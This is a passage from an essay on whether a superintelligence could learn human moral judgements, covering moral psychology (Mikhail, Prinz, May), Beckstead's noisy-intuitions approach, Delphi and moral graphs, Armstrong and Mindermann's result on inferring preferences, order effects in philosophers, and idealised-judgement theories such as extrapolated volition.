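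The legal scholar John Mikhail thinks distinctions of this kind belong to a *moral grammar*. In his theory, people are born with a moral faculty that follows rules to classify acts as intended or accidental, and harm as a means or a side effect. He thinks people are no more aware of these rules than of the rules of their language. If he is right, a superintelligence could study the word "wrong" the way linguists have studied "must".

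May agrees that much moral thinking is unconscious. He compares it to the way viewers of a film's opening scene can grasp, without reasoning it out, that a couple has just had a fight. But he rejects the stronger forms of the theory, in which conscious reasoning can't influence the moral faculty. He thinks moral intuitions are flexible, especially in childhood, and change with new information and cultural developments. The small effect in his meta-analysis also fits poorly with the idea of a strict moral grammar, because English speakers don't just slightly prefer "the cat sat" to "cat the sat". And if intuitions are as flexible as May thinks, a model of Alex's rules could become outdated when she learns something new about hens.

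### Feeling or reasoning

Prinz and May also disagree about what a moral judgement consists of. Prinz thinks emotions are part of it. When Alex judges that an act is wrong, her thought contains a negative feeling towards the act. Her lasting moral values are dispositions to have such feelings, including anger at other people and guilt about her own actions.

Prinz asked a class of undergraduates about Fred, who says that smoking marijuana is morally acceptable but feels disgust when his friends smoke it and shame after he tries it. About 68% thought Fred really believes it is wrong. Prinz then asked twenty others about Frank, who says smoking marijuana is wrong but feels no anger, disgust or shame about it. Nearly 90% thought Frank really finds it acceptable. These samples are small, and Prinz admits that ordinary people may be mistaken about what moral judgements are.

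Prinz puts more weight on experiments that change how people feel. In one, he and two colleagues gave people a bitter drink and found that they judged wrongdoing more severely. When one of the colleagues later warned drinkers not to let the taste affect their answers, they judged more mildly than a control group. Prinz also points to psychopaths, who feel little guilt and often fail to see what is wrong with their actions.

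May thinks that moral judgement depends on reasoning, most of it unconscious. He cites meta-analyses which found that provoking disgust, for example with a foul smell, has a tiny effect on moral judgement, or perhaps none. Psychopaths are impulsive, have short attention spans and learn poorly from punishment, so bad reasoning could explain many of their moral failings. Feelings also often come after the judgement. For example, people who give up meat for moral reasons are more likely to become disgusted by it.

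May has the better evidence about feelings unrelated to the act being judged, such as a bitter taste, because a meta-analysis is more reliable than a few individual experiments. But Prinz could accept this and still hold that the feelings an act itself provokes are part of judging it. He challenges his opponents to produce one clear case of moral judgement without emotion. May allows that twinges of feeling help people reason, but says they do this in every subject, including mathematics.

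The dispute affects what a superintelligence should do with Alex's feelings. Suppose she visits a slaughterhouse, feels sick, and concludes that buying cheap chicken is wrong. On Prinz's account, the sickness may be part of her conclusion, so a superintelligence that discarded it as noise would lose some of what it was trying to understand. On May's account, the superintelligence should find out what the feeling made her notice. It would learn little about chickens if the smell of bleach made her sick, but if the sight of injured birds did, it would have found a belief about suffering that it could examine separately.

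### Treating intuitions as data with errors

Some moral judgements are presumably mistaken, whatever they consist of. The philosopher Nick Beckstead suggests treating moral intuitions the way scientists treat imperfect measurements, and Muehlhauser has adopted his approach.

Suppose a scientist drops a ball and records its height at several moments, with a small error each time. She could draw a wiggly curve through every point, but it would copy her errors and make bad predictions. This is called overfitting. She could also pick the simplest possible line and ignore the points, which is underfitting. A good curve passes close to most of the points and misses some.

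In ethics, the intuitions are the points and the moral theories are the curves fitted to them. A theory that agrees with all of Alex's intuitions will copy her mistakes. A theory on which only pleasure matters, and which gives no weight to contrary intuitions, ignores most of the data. How closely a theory should follow the intuitions depends on how often they are wrong and in what way. So Beckstead considers hypotheses about the moral truth together with hypotheses about the processes that produce the errors.

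Muehlhauser uses the method to predict what he would value if he knew more and had longer to reflect. He doesn't think he is perceiving an objective moral truth. In his version, an intuition comes partly from his principles and partly from sources of error, such as an inborn disgust at spiders that he doesn't endorse on reflection. To find the errors, he asks how he might feel about a practice if he had grown up where it was common, or in another century, or with a tendency to depression. He would also practise on predictions he can check, such as what he will think about a particular case in two months.

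Asking more people helps only if they don't all make the same mistake. Suppose we want to know whether it is worse to kill a dog than a pig, and we start with even odds. We ask ten people, and all ten have the intuition that killing the dog is worse. If each of them is twice as likely to have this intuition if it is true as if it is false, each report favours it by 2 to 1.

If the ten people's errors are independent, we multiply the odds. Multiplying ten twos gives odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the principle, a probability of 99.9%.

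But perhaps a shared bias produced all ten reports, because all ten people grew up with dogs as pets and pigs as food. In that case, we can predict the other nine reports from the first, so they add no evidence. The odds are then only 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. Even this assumes that the shared influence is twice as likely to produce the intuition if the principle is true. If people would have grown fond of dogs whether or not the principle is true, the odds are still even.

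Beckstead concludes that when errors are common, biased and correlated, we have to rely heavily on what we believed beforehand, even if we have many intuitions. So a superintelligence could survey eight billion people and learn little more than it would from ten. It would do better to look for people whose upbringing gave them different biases. Studying Alex alone has the same problem, because all her intuitions come from one brain and one life.

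We have to use other moral beliefs to decide which moral intuitions are errors. A scientist who distrusts her measurements of the ball can buy a better instrument, but we have no better instrument for measuring wrongness. As May's analysis shows, discrediting a moral belief requires both evidence that it depends on some factor and the premise that this factor is morally irrelevant. For example, psychologists might show that people object to harming pets but not to factory farming mainly because pets are cute. Calling this a mistake also requires the moral claim that cuteness doesn't matter.

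### Machines that learn moral judgements

The best-known early attempt to predict moral judgements by machine was Delphi, a language model that Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements about everyday situations (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Delphi gave the correct answer for 92.8% of unseen examples from the same collection, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading language model of the time. It could also handle small changes of context. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, but approved of killing one to save a child and disapproved of killing one to please a child.

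An answer counted as "correct" if it matched the human judgement in the collection. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objected that Delphi could only approximate the views of the people it had learned from. The paper added that some of the training examples weren't moral judgements. Delphi's verdict on throwing a metal ball, for example, was that it is dangerous.

In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), other researchers tried to work out which moral theory best fitted Delphi's answers. They mention an earlier result in which Delphi rated running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four people to save one. This ranking reveals little about Delphi's moral theory, because someone who counts lives would agree with it, and so would someone who thinks both acts are wrong and killing four is worse.

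Jiang and colleagues compare the method behind Delphi to the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to look for patterns in the moral opinions of many people. Rawls later added that people should sometimes change a principle to fit their judgements and sometimes give up a widely held judgement that conflicts with justice. Delphi worked only from people's judgements, learning to predict popular opinions without separating principles from errors.

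A machine can also add its own errors. AI developers train *reward models* to predict which answers people will prefer, and use them to shape chatbots' behaviour. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models trained on identical human data but built on different language models. The reward models had different value biases, which the paper traced to the underlying language models. So two machines could learn from the same judgements by Alex and still reach different conclusions about what she values.

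Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to collect people's reasons as well as their verdicts. They recruited a representative sample of 500 Americans and asked each how a chatbot should answer one of three difficult questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion and one from a parent whose ten-year-old son won't do his homework. An AI interviewer asked participants what they would pay attention to when answering, and summarised their responses on a "values card". The researchers wanted to get from slogans such as "abortion is murder" to something more specific, such as helping the girl find people with more life experience to talk to.

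Participants then read short stories, written by GPT-4, about someone who moves from one value to another, and said whether the person had become wiser. When most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method devised for web pages. It gives a value more credit for being judged wiser than another value that itself ranks highly. On the abortion question, "informed autonomy" was the most common value among women who had had or considered an abortion. This value rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. Of all participants, 89% thought their own value had a fair place in the graph.

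The moral graph goes further than Delphi because people themselves judge which values improve on others. But GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have been agreeing with good storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and note that people in very different cultures might not agree as readily as Americans did. They hope a superintelligence could add new values and arrows for people to check, but warn that the graph might be a poor guide to situations very unlike any people have faced.

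The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong (2026) argues in *Value generalisation Theory of Change* that AI systems need *value generalisation*, the ability to extend human values correctly to situations that neither people nor the AI has met before. He thinks an AI should first notice that a situation is new in a way that matters, then choose the concepts that apply to it before reaching a verdict. In his view, current language models are good at discussing concepts but bad at noticing that someone has given them the wrong ones.

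Armstrong's example is based on an old story in which Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes responds by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong told the language model Claude Fable 5 that Diogenes was gripping a small pale fellow by the neck and arguing that the fellow was too stupid to be human. The model's response mentioned the similarity to the old story but said the fellow was clearly human, without raising the possibility that he was a chicken. One exchange is weak evidence of a general failing, and value generalisation is still mostly a research plan, though Armstrong calls his early results promising.

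He doesn't expect greater intelligence to solve the problem by itself. An AI can correct its ideas about chickens by testing them against the world. But in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, he writes that even unlimited observation and computing power would not be enough to extend values to new cases, because this involves moral choices that observation doesn't settle.

### Telling values from mistakes

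Armstrong had helped to prove a related result nine years earlier. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an observer could work out what a person wants from what she does. They divide the problem into three parts. The person's *policy*, π, is what she would do in every possible situation. Her *reward function*, R, is what she wants. Her *planner*, p, turns what she wants into actions, and includes all her biases and lapses. So

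p(R) = π.

The observer knows π perfectly and has to find p and R. This is like trying to identify two numbers when all you know is that they add up to ten. For any reward function whatever, some planner would turn it into exactly the behaviour we see. Suppose Alex says that she cares about hens and then buys the cheapest chicken in the shop. All of these explanations fit:

- She cares about hens but is weak-willed when she shops.
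- She wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, including saying one thing and buying another, and never makes a mistake.
- She wants nothing, and would behave this way whatever she wanted.
- She wants hens to suffer, but her planning works in reverse, so she behaves just like a weak-willed person who cares about them.

More observation can't rule any of them out, because they all predict the same behaviour in every situation. Asking Alex can't either, because her answers are part of her behaviour.

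Scientists who have several explanations for the same data usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it. By this measure, the explanations that Alex never makes a mistake and that she wants nothing are among the simplest possible, because each requires little more than a description of what she does. The explanation that she wants hens to suffer is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only reverses her wants and her planning. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't claim to have proved, that the sensible explanation is probably more complicated than the first two, because it has to include every human bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

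They see their result as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". To infer what Alex wants from what she does, an observer, even a superintelligent one, needs *normative assumptions* about which wants are likely or what counts as reasonable behaviour. They write that without these assumptions, current methods can't find a sensible reward function "no matter how powerful they become".

One reply is that people already solve this problem. If Alex puts salt in her coffee and pulls a face, everyone can see that she meant to use sugar. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some normative assumptions, because they often reach the same conclusions about one another's wants and mistakes. A superintelligence could adopt these assumptions too, but it would have to get them almost exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement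 Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild errors about how a person's wants lead to her behaviour can produce very large errors about what she wants. A full account of that connection would be a huge achievement, since it would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

People don't always share the same assumptions, either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. If the two groups also disagree about what counts as a mistake, the superintelligence will have to choose between their views.

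Another reply is to look inside Alex's head, as empathic metaethics proposes. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be trusting the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, believe from his confidence that he has the tens, and want to flatter him by letting him win.

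We can't tell from the call alone whether Alice wants to win or lose, but we could if she were a computer program and we could read her code. One possible program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if the chance is below one half. Only a player who wants to lose would use the second program.

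This is a good reply to the theorem, which is only about behaviour. It is harder to apply to a person, because the code is readable only if its variables have accurate names, like "chance of winning". Alex's brain has no such labels, so a superintelligence would have to work out which activity is a want, which is a belief and which is a lapse. If it found nothing in her brain that makes her plan for the opposite of what she wants, it could dismiss the idea that she secretly wants hens to suffer. But two observers could agree about what every neuron does and still disagree about whether her liking for a bargain is one of her values or a temptation that keeps her from acting on them.

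### Which judgements to endorse

Even if a superintelligence overcame all these difficulties and could predict every moral judgement anyone would make, it still might not know which judgements to endorse. For example, a perfect model of the Parisians who burned cats for entertainment would have predicted that they saw nothing wrong with it.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* raised this problem for Delphi, a much cruder system. Jiang and colleagues had presented Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, or what people think is right. The paper argued that a machine that gives a moral verdict on any situation is prescribing what people should do, even if its makers meant it only to predict people's judgements.

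Defenders of the decoding approach could answer that a complete model would also include people's judgements about their own judgements. Alex feels disgust at spiders but doesn't think they have done anything wrong. A Parisian who enjoyed the burning might also have believed it was wicked to torment a helpless creature for fun, without applying this to cats. The superintelligence could find such conflicts and work out which of his judgements he would keep if he noticed the conflicts.

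This would be enough if "wrong" meant something like "against the principles I would hold after reflection", which is close to how Muehlhauser thinks of his own moral judgements. An error would then be a departure from the person's own principles, which a superintelligence could find by studying the person. Linguists can similarly tell a slip of the tongue from a rule of English by finding out which sentences speakers would correct. Once they know the rules English speakers follow, they don't need to ask whether those are the right rules for English.

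Moral realists think that a moral judgement can be wrong even if it fits everything else a person values. Suppose a slave-owner in the American South had reflected for years and found that slavery fitted all his deepest principles. A realist who believes that slavery is wrong would say that he was still mistaken, and that his principles were wrong too. On this view, ethics resembles arithmetic. Psychologists could build a model that predicted every child's answer to an addition problem, including the wrong answers of children who forget to carry the one. But the psychologists would know which answers were correct only because they can add. Likewise, a superintelligence could know which human moral judgements were correct only if it could answer moral questions for itself.

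## Intelligence amplification and idealised judgement

A superintelligence that had to answer moral questions for itself would need its extra intelligence to help with them. Psychologists have looked for evidence that intelligence helps by comparing the moral judgements of people who differ in ability and training. Philosophers have asked what an ordinary person would conclude if she knew far more and could think for far longer, and whether her conclusions would have any authority over us. Both kinds of work also bear on *intelligence amplification*, the raising of existing minds' thinking ability. People might do this through biological enhancement, close work with AI, or brain emulation, in which a computer runs a detailed model of someone's brain.

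### What more intelligence could add

A more intelligent mind might know more facts, reason more logically, contradict itself less, remember more cases, imagine other lives better, have fewer biases, or think faster. Each of these advantages would correct some moral mistakes but could leave others uncorrected.

| Improvement | A mistake it would correct | A mistake it could leave |
|---|---|---|
| More facts | A farmer castrates piglets without painkillers because he thinks they feel nothing. | A farmer knows that it hurts them and thinks this doesn't matter. |
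| Better logic | A judge knows that most burglars are poor, infers that most poor people are burglars, and refuses them bail. | A judge reasons perfectly from the premise that poor people deserve less freedom. |
| More consistency | A man condemns his neighbour for hitting a child but hits his own. | He notices the conflict and decides that both of them may hit children. |
| Better memory for cases | A teacher punishes a girl more harshly than she punished boys for the same thing, because she has forgotten the boys. | A teacher remembers every case and has been too harsh in all of them. |
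| Richer imagination | A manager puts a single father on night shifts without picturing what this will do to his family. | A torturer pictures his victim's pain vividly and uses this to make it worse. |
| Fewer biases | A donor helps one child in a photograph instead of a hundred children in a table of figures. | A donor compares the numbers fairly but counts only children of his own religion. |
| More time | A nurse in a hurry lies to a patient, though with an hour to think she would have found a kind way to tell the truth. | A slave-owner reflects for years and still thinks slavery is right. |

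The farmer who thinks the piglets' pain doesn't matter could learn everything about pigs without changing his mind, because, as Hume argued, facts about what is don't by themselves imply what ought to be. Greater intelligence would correct him only if thinking can reveal what matters, or if he has other values that conflict with his indifference.

Even when someone's values conflict, logic doesn't determine which one they should give up. Suppose a woman thinks it is wrong to keep a dog in a crate too narrow for it to turn round, but sees nothing wrong with keeping a pig that way. She then learns that pigs suffer from it as much as dogs do, and she finds no other difference that seems to matter. She could start objecting to the pig's crate or stop objecting to the dog's. Most people would expect her to start objecting to the pig's, but they expect this because of their views about suffering.

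Extra time might help moral thinking more than it helps science. Wei Dai has suggested that AI could speed up philosophy more than technology, because scientists often have to wait for experimental results and philosophers don't. That is plausible for problems like the woman's, but less so for moral lessons that people learned by living differently. Opponents of women's suffrage predicted that it would ruin families, and many people changed their minds only after they had seen women vote.

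### Order effects in professional philosophers

Nobody can yet test a superintelligence's moral judgement, but we can test people who have spent years practising moral reasoning. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral cases in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as it affected the other groups', though few philosophers would say it should make any difference. It also affected which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. Of those who read the switch version of the trolley problem before the footbridge version, 62% accepted that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who read the footbridge version first.

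*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a larger experiment that gave philosophers ample opportunity to do better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read the switch case, with a runaway boxcar instead of a trolley, and a second case in which someone stops the boxcar either by pushing a person in front of it or by dropping him through a trapdoor. They rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral.

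On average, participants rated pulling the switch 3.2 (slightly good) when they read about it first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when they read about it second. Only 24% gave pulling the switch and pushing the man the same rating when the switch came first, compared with 45% when it came second. People who have just condemned the push seem to feel some pressure to treat the switch the same way.

The philosophers' order effects were again about as large as everyone else's. Those who specialised in ethics, or who said they already had stable opinions about such cases, did no better than the others. When the order changed, the share who rated both acts equally rose from 26% to 56% among the ethics professors and from 42% to 52% among the other philosophers. The sample of ethics professors was too small for this to be good evidence that they did worse, but it doesn't suggest that they did better.

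Half the participants also received instructions to think about arguments on both sides and about other ways of describing each case. They had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering, and they took about twice as long as the others. This didn't reduce the order effects either.

Another part of the experiment tested the effect of wording. Some participants imagined that a disease was about to kill 800 people. They chose between a programme that would save 200 of them for certain and one with a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read about a nuclear accident with different numbers. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of people saved, and 79% chose it when they were described in terms of deaths. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 43% and 83%.

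Some psychologists think there might be a good reason for this, because if people take "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200", the certain option looks better in that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation, because philosophers who knew about these experiments should have understood that the numbers were exact, yet the wording affected them just as much. Their larger study did fail to replicate one of their earlier results, as the order of the cases made no clear difference to whether philosophers accepted the principle about means and side effects.

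Schwitzgebel (2015) concludes that if order can sway experts this easily, their judgements about such cases may be too unstable to build theories on. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that some philosophers answered earlier experiments on ordinary people with the "expertise defence", the claim that trained philosophers would be less prone to such errors. It also reports that other researchers have since confirmed the order effects in philosophers.

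One reason training might not help is that moral philosophers rarely find out whether they were right, whereas a chess player who makes a bad move loses the game and learns from it. More intelligence wouldn't supply this feedback. Schwitzgebel and Cushman still suspect that people with enough expertise would resist the effects. They would not expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known work on trolley cases, to change her mind because of the order she read them in.

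A superintelligence could easily detect whether the order in which it considers cases sways its judgements. It could judge pulling the switch and pushing the man in one order, erase its memory of doing so, judge them in the other order, and compare the results. If it rated the two acts equally in one order and differently in the other, it would know that at least one of its judgements depended on something irrelevant, but it would still have to decide whether the acts are morally different.

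### Intelligence and moral judgement

Other researchers have compared people's thinking ability with their moral judgements. One popular measure of this ability is the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of simple problems with tempting wrong answers. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Schwitzgebel and Cushman note that philosophers do unusually well on this test, so they were open to order effects despite being good at checking their first thoughts.

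Many studies have found that people who put more effort into thinking are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. But psychologists who combined three studies with 675 participants found almost no correlation (−0.02) between intelligence and this willingness. They concluded that if careful reasoning leads people to accept the sacrifice, their inclination to reason carefully matters, not their intelligence.

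Even the role of careful reasoning is in doubt. On Greene's dual-process theory, helping or hindering deliberate thought should change how often people accept the sacrifice. Rehren combined experiments that tried to change how much people deliberated, for example by making them answer quickly. The overall effect was in the predicted direction but was not statistically significant, so it could easily have been due to chance. The result was the same when he looked only at cases like the footbridge, where the theory should work best.

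A clear relationship wouldn't have settled much anyway, because philosophers disagree about whether it is right to push the man. If intelligent people approved of it more often, utilitarians would say that intelligence improves moral judgement, and their opponents would say that it helps people talk themselves out of a sound intuition.

Studies of children have tried to measure how maturely they reason about moral questions, rather than which side they take. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025) reviews more than eighty years of this research. In 1941, one writer claimed science had shown that people's moral character improves with their intelligence, but he gave no evidence that his tests of character were reliable. Later studies often found that gifted children reasoned better about morality. Many of these studies equated giftedness with intelligence, although schools also use "gifted"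 to describe other talents. In a 1956 study, highly intelligent children did better than average children on two measures of moral judgement, but older children of average intelligence did better than younger, more intelligent ones. This would make sense if children learn a lot about morality from experience.

In 2016, two German researchers measured children's intelligence directly. They showed 129 children aged six to eight picture stories in which a child steals sweets, hides someone's things, picks on someone or refuses to share, and asked how the wrongdoer would feel and why. The children's intelligence was unrelated to whether they expected the wrongdoer to feel bad and to the reasons they gave. The review criticises this study too, partly because the researchers interviewed some children at school and others at home.

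In a 2025 study described by the magazine GOOD, Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates tested the verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning of 1,320 adults and asked them how much they valued six moral concerns, including care, equality and loyalty. Surprisingly, people with higher ability rated all six as less important. Dolan (2025) adds in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* that the pattern appeared in two separate samples and was the same for men and women.

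This doesn't show that intelligent people behave worse or judge particular cases worse. People answering this kind of questionnaire rate how far they agree with broad statements, and those who quickly think of exceptions may agree less strongly. For example, someone who thinks loyalty is good in a friend and bad in a gangster might give it a middling score.

Other evidence suggests that intelligence and bad character are largely unrelated. Psychologists call psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism the "dark triad". All three involve disregard for other people and a tendency to manipulate them. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis of 143 studies, found no meaningful relationship between intelligence and any of these traits, apart from a small negative correlation with one component of psychopathy. This is evidence against the idea that clever people have more of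 these traits because manipulation takes skill.

We can infer little from these results about a mind far beyond ours, because everyone in the studies had a human brain, a human childhood and an intelligence within the human range. If researchers found that the cleverest chimpanzees were no better at algebra than the rest, they would be wrong to conclude that no mind could do algebra. Moral insight might likewise depend on abilities that no human has.

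Optimists can't rely on evidence from humans either. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall suggested that machines may be more moral than we are, and pointed out that people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that this pattern may be due to features of human brains and societies that needn't apply to a machine. For example, a clever person may stay out of prison because she has a good job to lose. They also warn that people tend to like intelligence and so expect it to come with other good qualities, such as honesty and modesty.

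### Idealised judgement as a standard

Philosophers have also suggested improving on present moral opinions by asking what a person would judge if she had learned more, reasoned better and reflected longer. This is her *idealised judgement*.

People already do something similar for one another. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online reference work, gives the example of a friend who asks you to fetch orange juice from the fridge. There isn't any, but there is lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you expect your friend would ask for it if he knew what was in the fridge. For moral questions, the entry describes an improved version of a person, who would know more facts, consider more arguments, and understand and control herself better.

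The last of these could matter a lot, because people can be badly wrong about why they make their choices. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two women from photographs. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give a man the photograph he had rejected, and asked him to explain his choice. Few noticed the switch. One man said he had chosen the woman because he liked her smile, though the woman he had actually chosen looked solemn.

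*Ideal adviser theories* say that what is good for a person, or right for her to do, depends on what an idealised version of her would advise. The advice is for the person as she is now. Suppose Alex is visiting Tokyo and doesn't speak Japanese. An idealised Alex would speak perfect Japanese and wouldn't want a phrasebook for herself, but she would want the actual Alex to carry one. Peter Railton, whose ideal agent appeared in one of Muehlhauser's imagined exchanges, has defended such a theory.

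An idealised judgement could be evidence of what is morally right, or it could determine what is morally right. A jury's verdict is evidence that a man committed a burglary, and it also makes him a convicted burglar. For a moral realist, an idealised judgement is only evidence, and could still be wrong. In Arbital's theory it is more like the conviction, because "right" refers to whatever Alex's present way of thinking would lead to under better conditions. If a trustworthy AI told her that after enough thought she wouldn't want to eat cows, she would have learned something about whether it is right to eat them. On this theory, a superintelligence would have a clear advantage over her, because it could work out far more accurately what she would conclude.

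Under this theory, something isn't right just because Alex comes to approve of it. If she took a pill that made her want to kill people, killing would still be wrong, because the word "right" as she uses it now refers to the conclusions of her present way of thinking. Arbital compares this to counting apples. If there are six apples on the table, a pill that makes her see seven doesn't change how many there are.

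In 2004, Yudkowsky applied the idea to humanity as a whole in a proposal called *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV). An AI would act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together. It would follow these wishes where they agree, and respect our wishes about how to extrapolate them. CEV differs from the moral rightness proposal because the AI would look for what people would want under better conditions rather than for an objective moral truth.

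Muehlhauser and Helm see several advantages in this approach. It leaves room for moral progress, so it avoids Bostrom's worry about making present mistakes permanent. As Arbital points out, the ancient Greeks might have told a superintelligence to promote a glorious death in battle. Extrapolation might also bring people's values closer together. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine that Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah. If both learned that neither exists, their desires might become more alike. Believers will reject the premise, but the example shows how disagreement about facts can make people's values differ.

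They also suggest where to look for the values to extrapolate. The brain seems to have at least two ways of assigning value to an action. An older, simpler system repeats whatever worked before, and a slower one works out what each action would lead to. If Alex buys the cheapest chicken out of habit but would choose differently after considering the consequences, the considered choice may be closer to what she would endorse on reflection. People's values could therefore be more consistent than their behaviour. But this approach requires deciding that the slower system has more authority, and Alex might not always agree. For example, she may value her habit of hugging her son more than any calculation.

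### Thousands of copies

Muehlhauser imagines how he would idealise his own judgement if there were no practical limits. Scientists scan his brain without harming it and build a computer model that behaves almost exactly like it. The model wakes in a virtual world with his memories and personality. The scientists then make thousands of copies, some of which live together and others in isolation.

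The copies run thousands of times faster than a human brain, so they can do ages of thinking in a few months. They collect evidence and arguments about morality. They have various experiences, in different orders, and think about them. They talk to copies of people with different values, and perhaps to chatbots that simulate people from the past or from other worlds. Finally, they discuss which values seem best, strike bargains where they still differ, and explain to the original Muehlhauser what they think he should value. He can accept or reject their advice.

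Muehlhauser uses the story to make his moral judgements more definite, though he doesn't think anything like this will ever happen. When he says that some kind of animal matters morally, he is forecasting roughly what these copies would tell him. The outcome of a process described in detail is easier to forecast than what "a wiser version of me" would think.

The variety of experiences also makes it possible to check for order effects. Ten experiences can come in 3,628,800 orders, far too many for a few thousand copies to try, but the copies could test a random sample. If 1,000 isolated copies each had the experiences in a randomly chosen order and all reached the same verdict, we could be about 95% confident that no more than three orders in every thousand would lead to a different one. The copies would have to be isolated because otherwise they could agree just by persuading one another.

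If Muehlhauser wants to know what he would value on reflection, agreement among a thousand copies of him is excellent evidence. It is weaker evidence of a moral truth that doesn't depend on him, because the copies all began with his brain and memories and might share a mistake.

### Why reflection might not give one answer

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), the philosopher David Sobel argued that nobody could have all the information an ideal adviser needs. To compare two lives, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. But some lives, such as that of an Amish woman who has never heard of the alternatives, feel the way they do partly because the person living them has known nothing else. An adviser who had already spent ten years as a Manhattan banker couldn't find out what that woman's life is like. What the adviser learned from each life would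 depend on which one she had lived first.

Sobel considered letting the adviser forget each life before starting the next, then giving her all the memories back at the end. But she might be unable to make sense of them. Even if she did form an opinion, it's not clear why we should trust it more than the ones she held during each life. He also worried that the adviser might see the actual person as we would see someone with severe brain damage, and decide that such a limited life isn't worth living.

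Dividing the work among many copies avoids part of the problem. One copy could live as an Amish woman and another as a banker, and neither would have to forget anything. But an adviser who had lived neither life would still have to compare their reports, and if each copy said its own life was better, the adviser would have to decide which to believe.

Connie Rosati raised a related objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). What people can appreciate depends on their character. A timid woman may be unable to grasp what is good about a life of adventure, however many facts she has, until she becomes bolder. So giving her full information would mean changing who she is, perhaps many times. The resulting person might be so different that the timid woman would have no more reason to take her advice than a stranger's.

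A defender could reply that the changes should come in small steps, and that the person should approve each one beforehand. People often accept this kind of change. A medical student, for example, knows that her training will make her less squeamish, and is happy about it. But a long series of small changes can still end somewhere the person would have rejected at the start.

Muehlhauser's story contains a different reply, which is that he keeps the right to reject his copies' advice. This protects him from advisers he no longer recognises as himself, but he could also reject good advice. If the copies told him after an age of thought that he shouldn't eat oysters, and their argument was too long for him to follow, he would have to decide whether to trust them.

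The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), concentrates on the choice of procedure for idealising a person. Alex might reflect alone or in company, for a century or a million years, with her emotions as they are or with less anger, and these procedures could lead to different values. If what is right for Alex depends on her idealised judgement, there has to be some reason for using one procedure rather than another.

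Alex could ask which procedure an idealised version of herself would choose, but she would need a procedure to find that out too. Suppose a solitary Alex would recommend reflecting alone, and a sociable Alex would recommend reflecting in company. Each procedure then supports itself, and more intelligence wouldn't settle which one to use.

Arbital's theory faces this difficulty when it separates valid arguments from things that merely change someone's mind. A superintelligence might find a pattern of rotating spirals that would make anyone who saw it believe anything, and nobody would count that as learning. A more realistic case is a speech with music that moves Alex to tears and convinces her to give up meat. The speech may have helped her see what a pig goes through, or it may have worked because of the music. Arbital proposes using the standards for good arguments that Alex herself would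 endorse, but reflection could change those standards too.

One reply to Carlsmith is that the procedures may agree about most things. It is hard to think of a reasonable way of idealising Alex that would end with her approving of torture for fun, so some moral questions could have firm answers even if others don't. Moral realists can also reply that different answers only show that some procedures are unreliable. If two people add the same column of figures in different ways and get different totals, at least one has made a mistake, because the correct total doesn't depend on the method. But someone who thinks the procedure is what makes an act right can't give this second reply.

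Carlsmith thinks Alex can still learn from what different idealised versions of her would think, as she might learn from wise friends who disagree. But he also thinks she will still have to make some choices about what to value herself.

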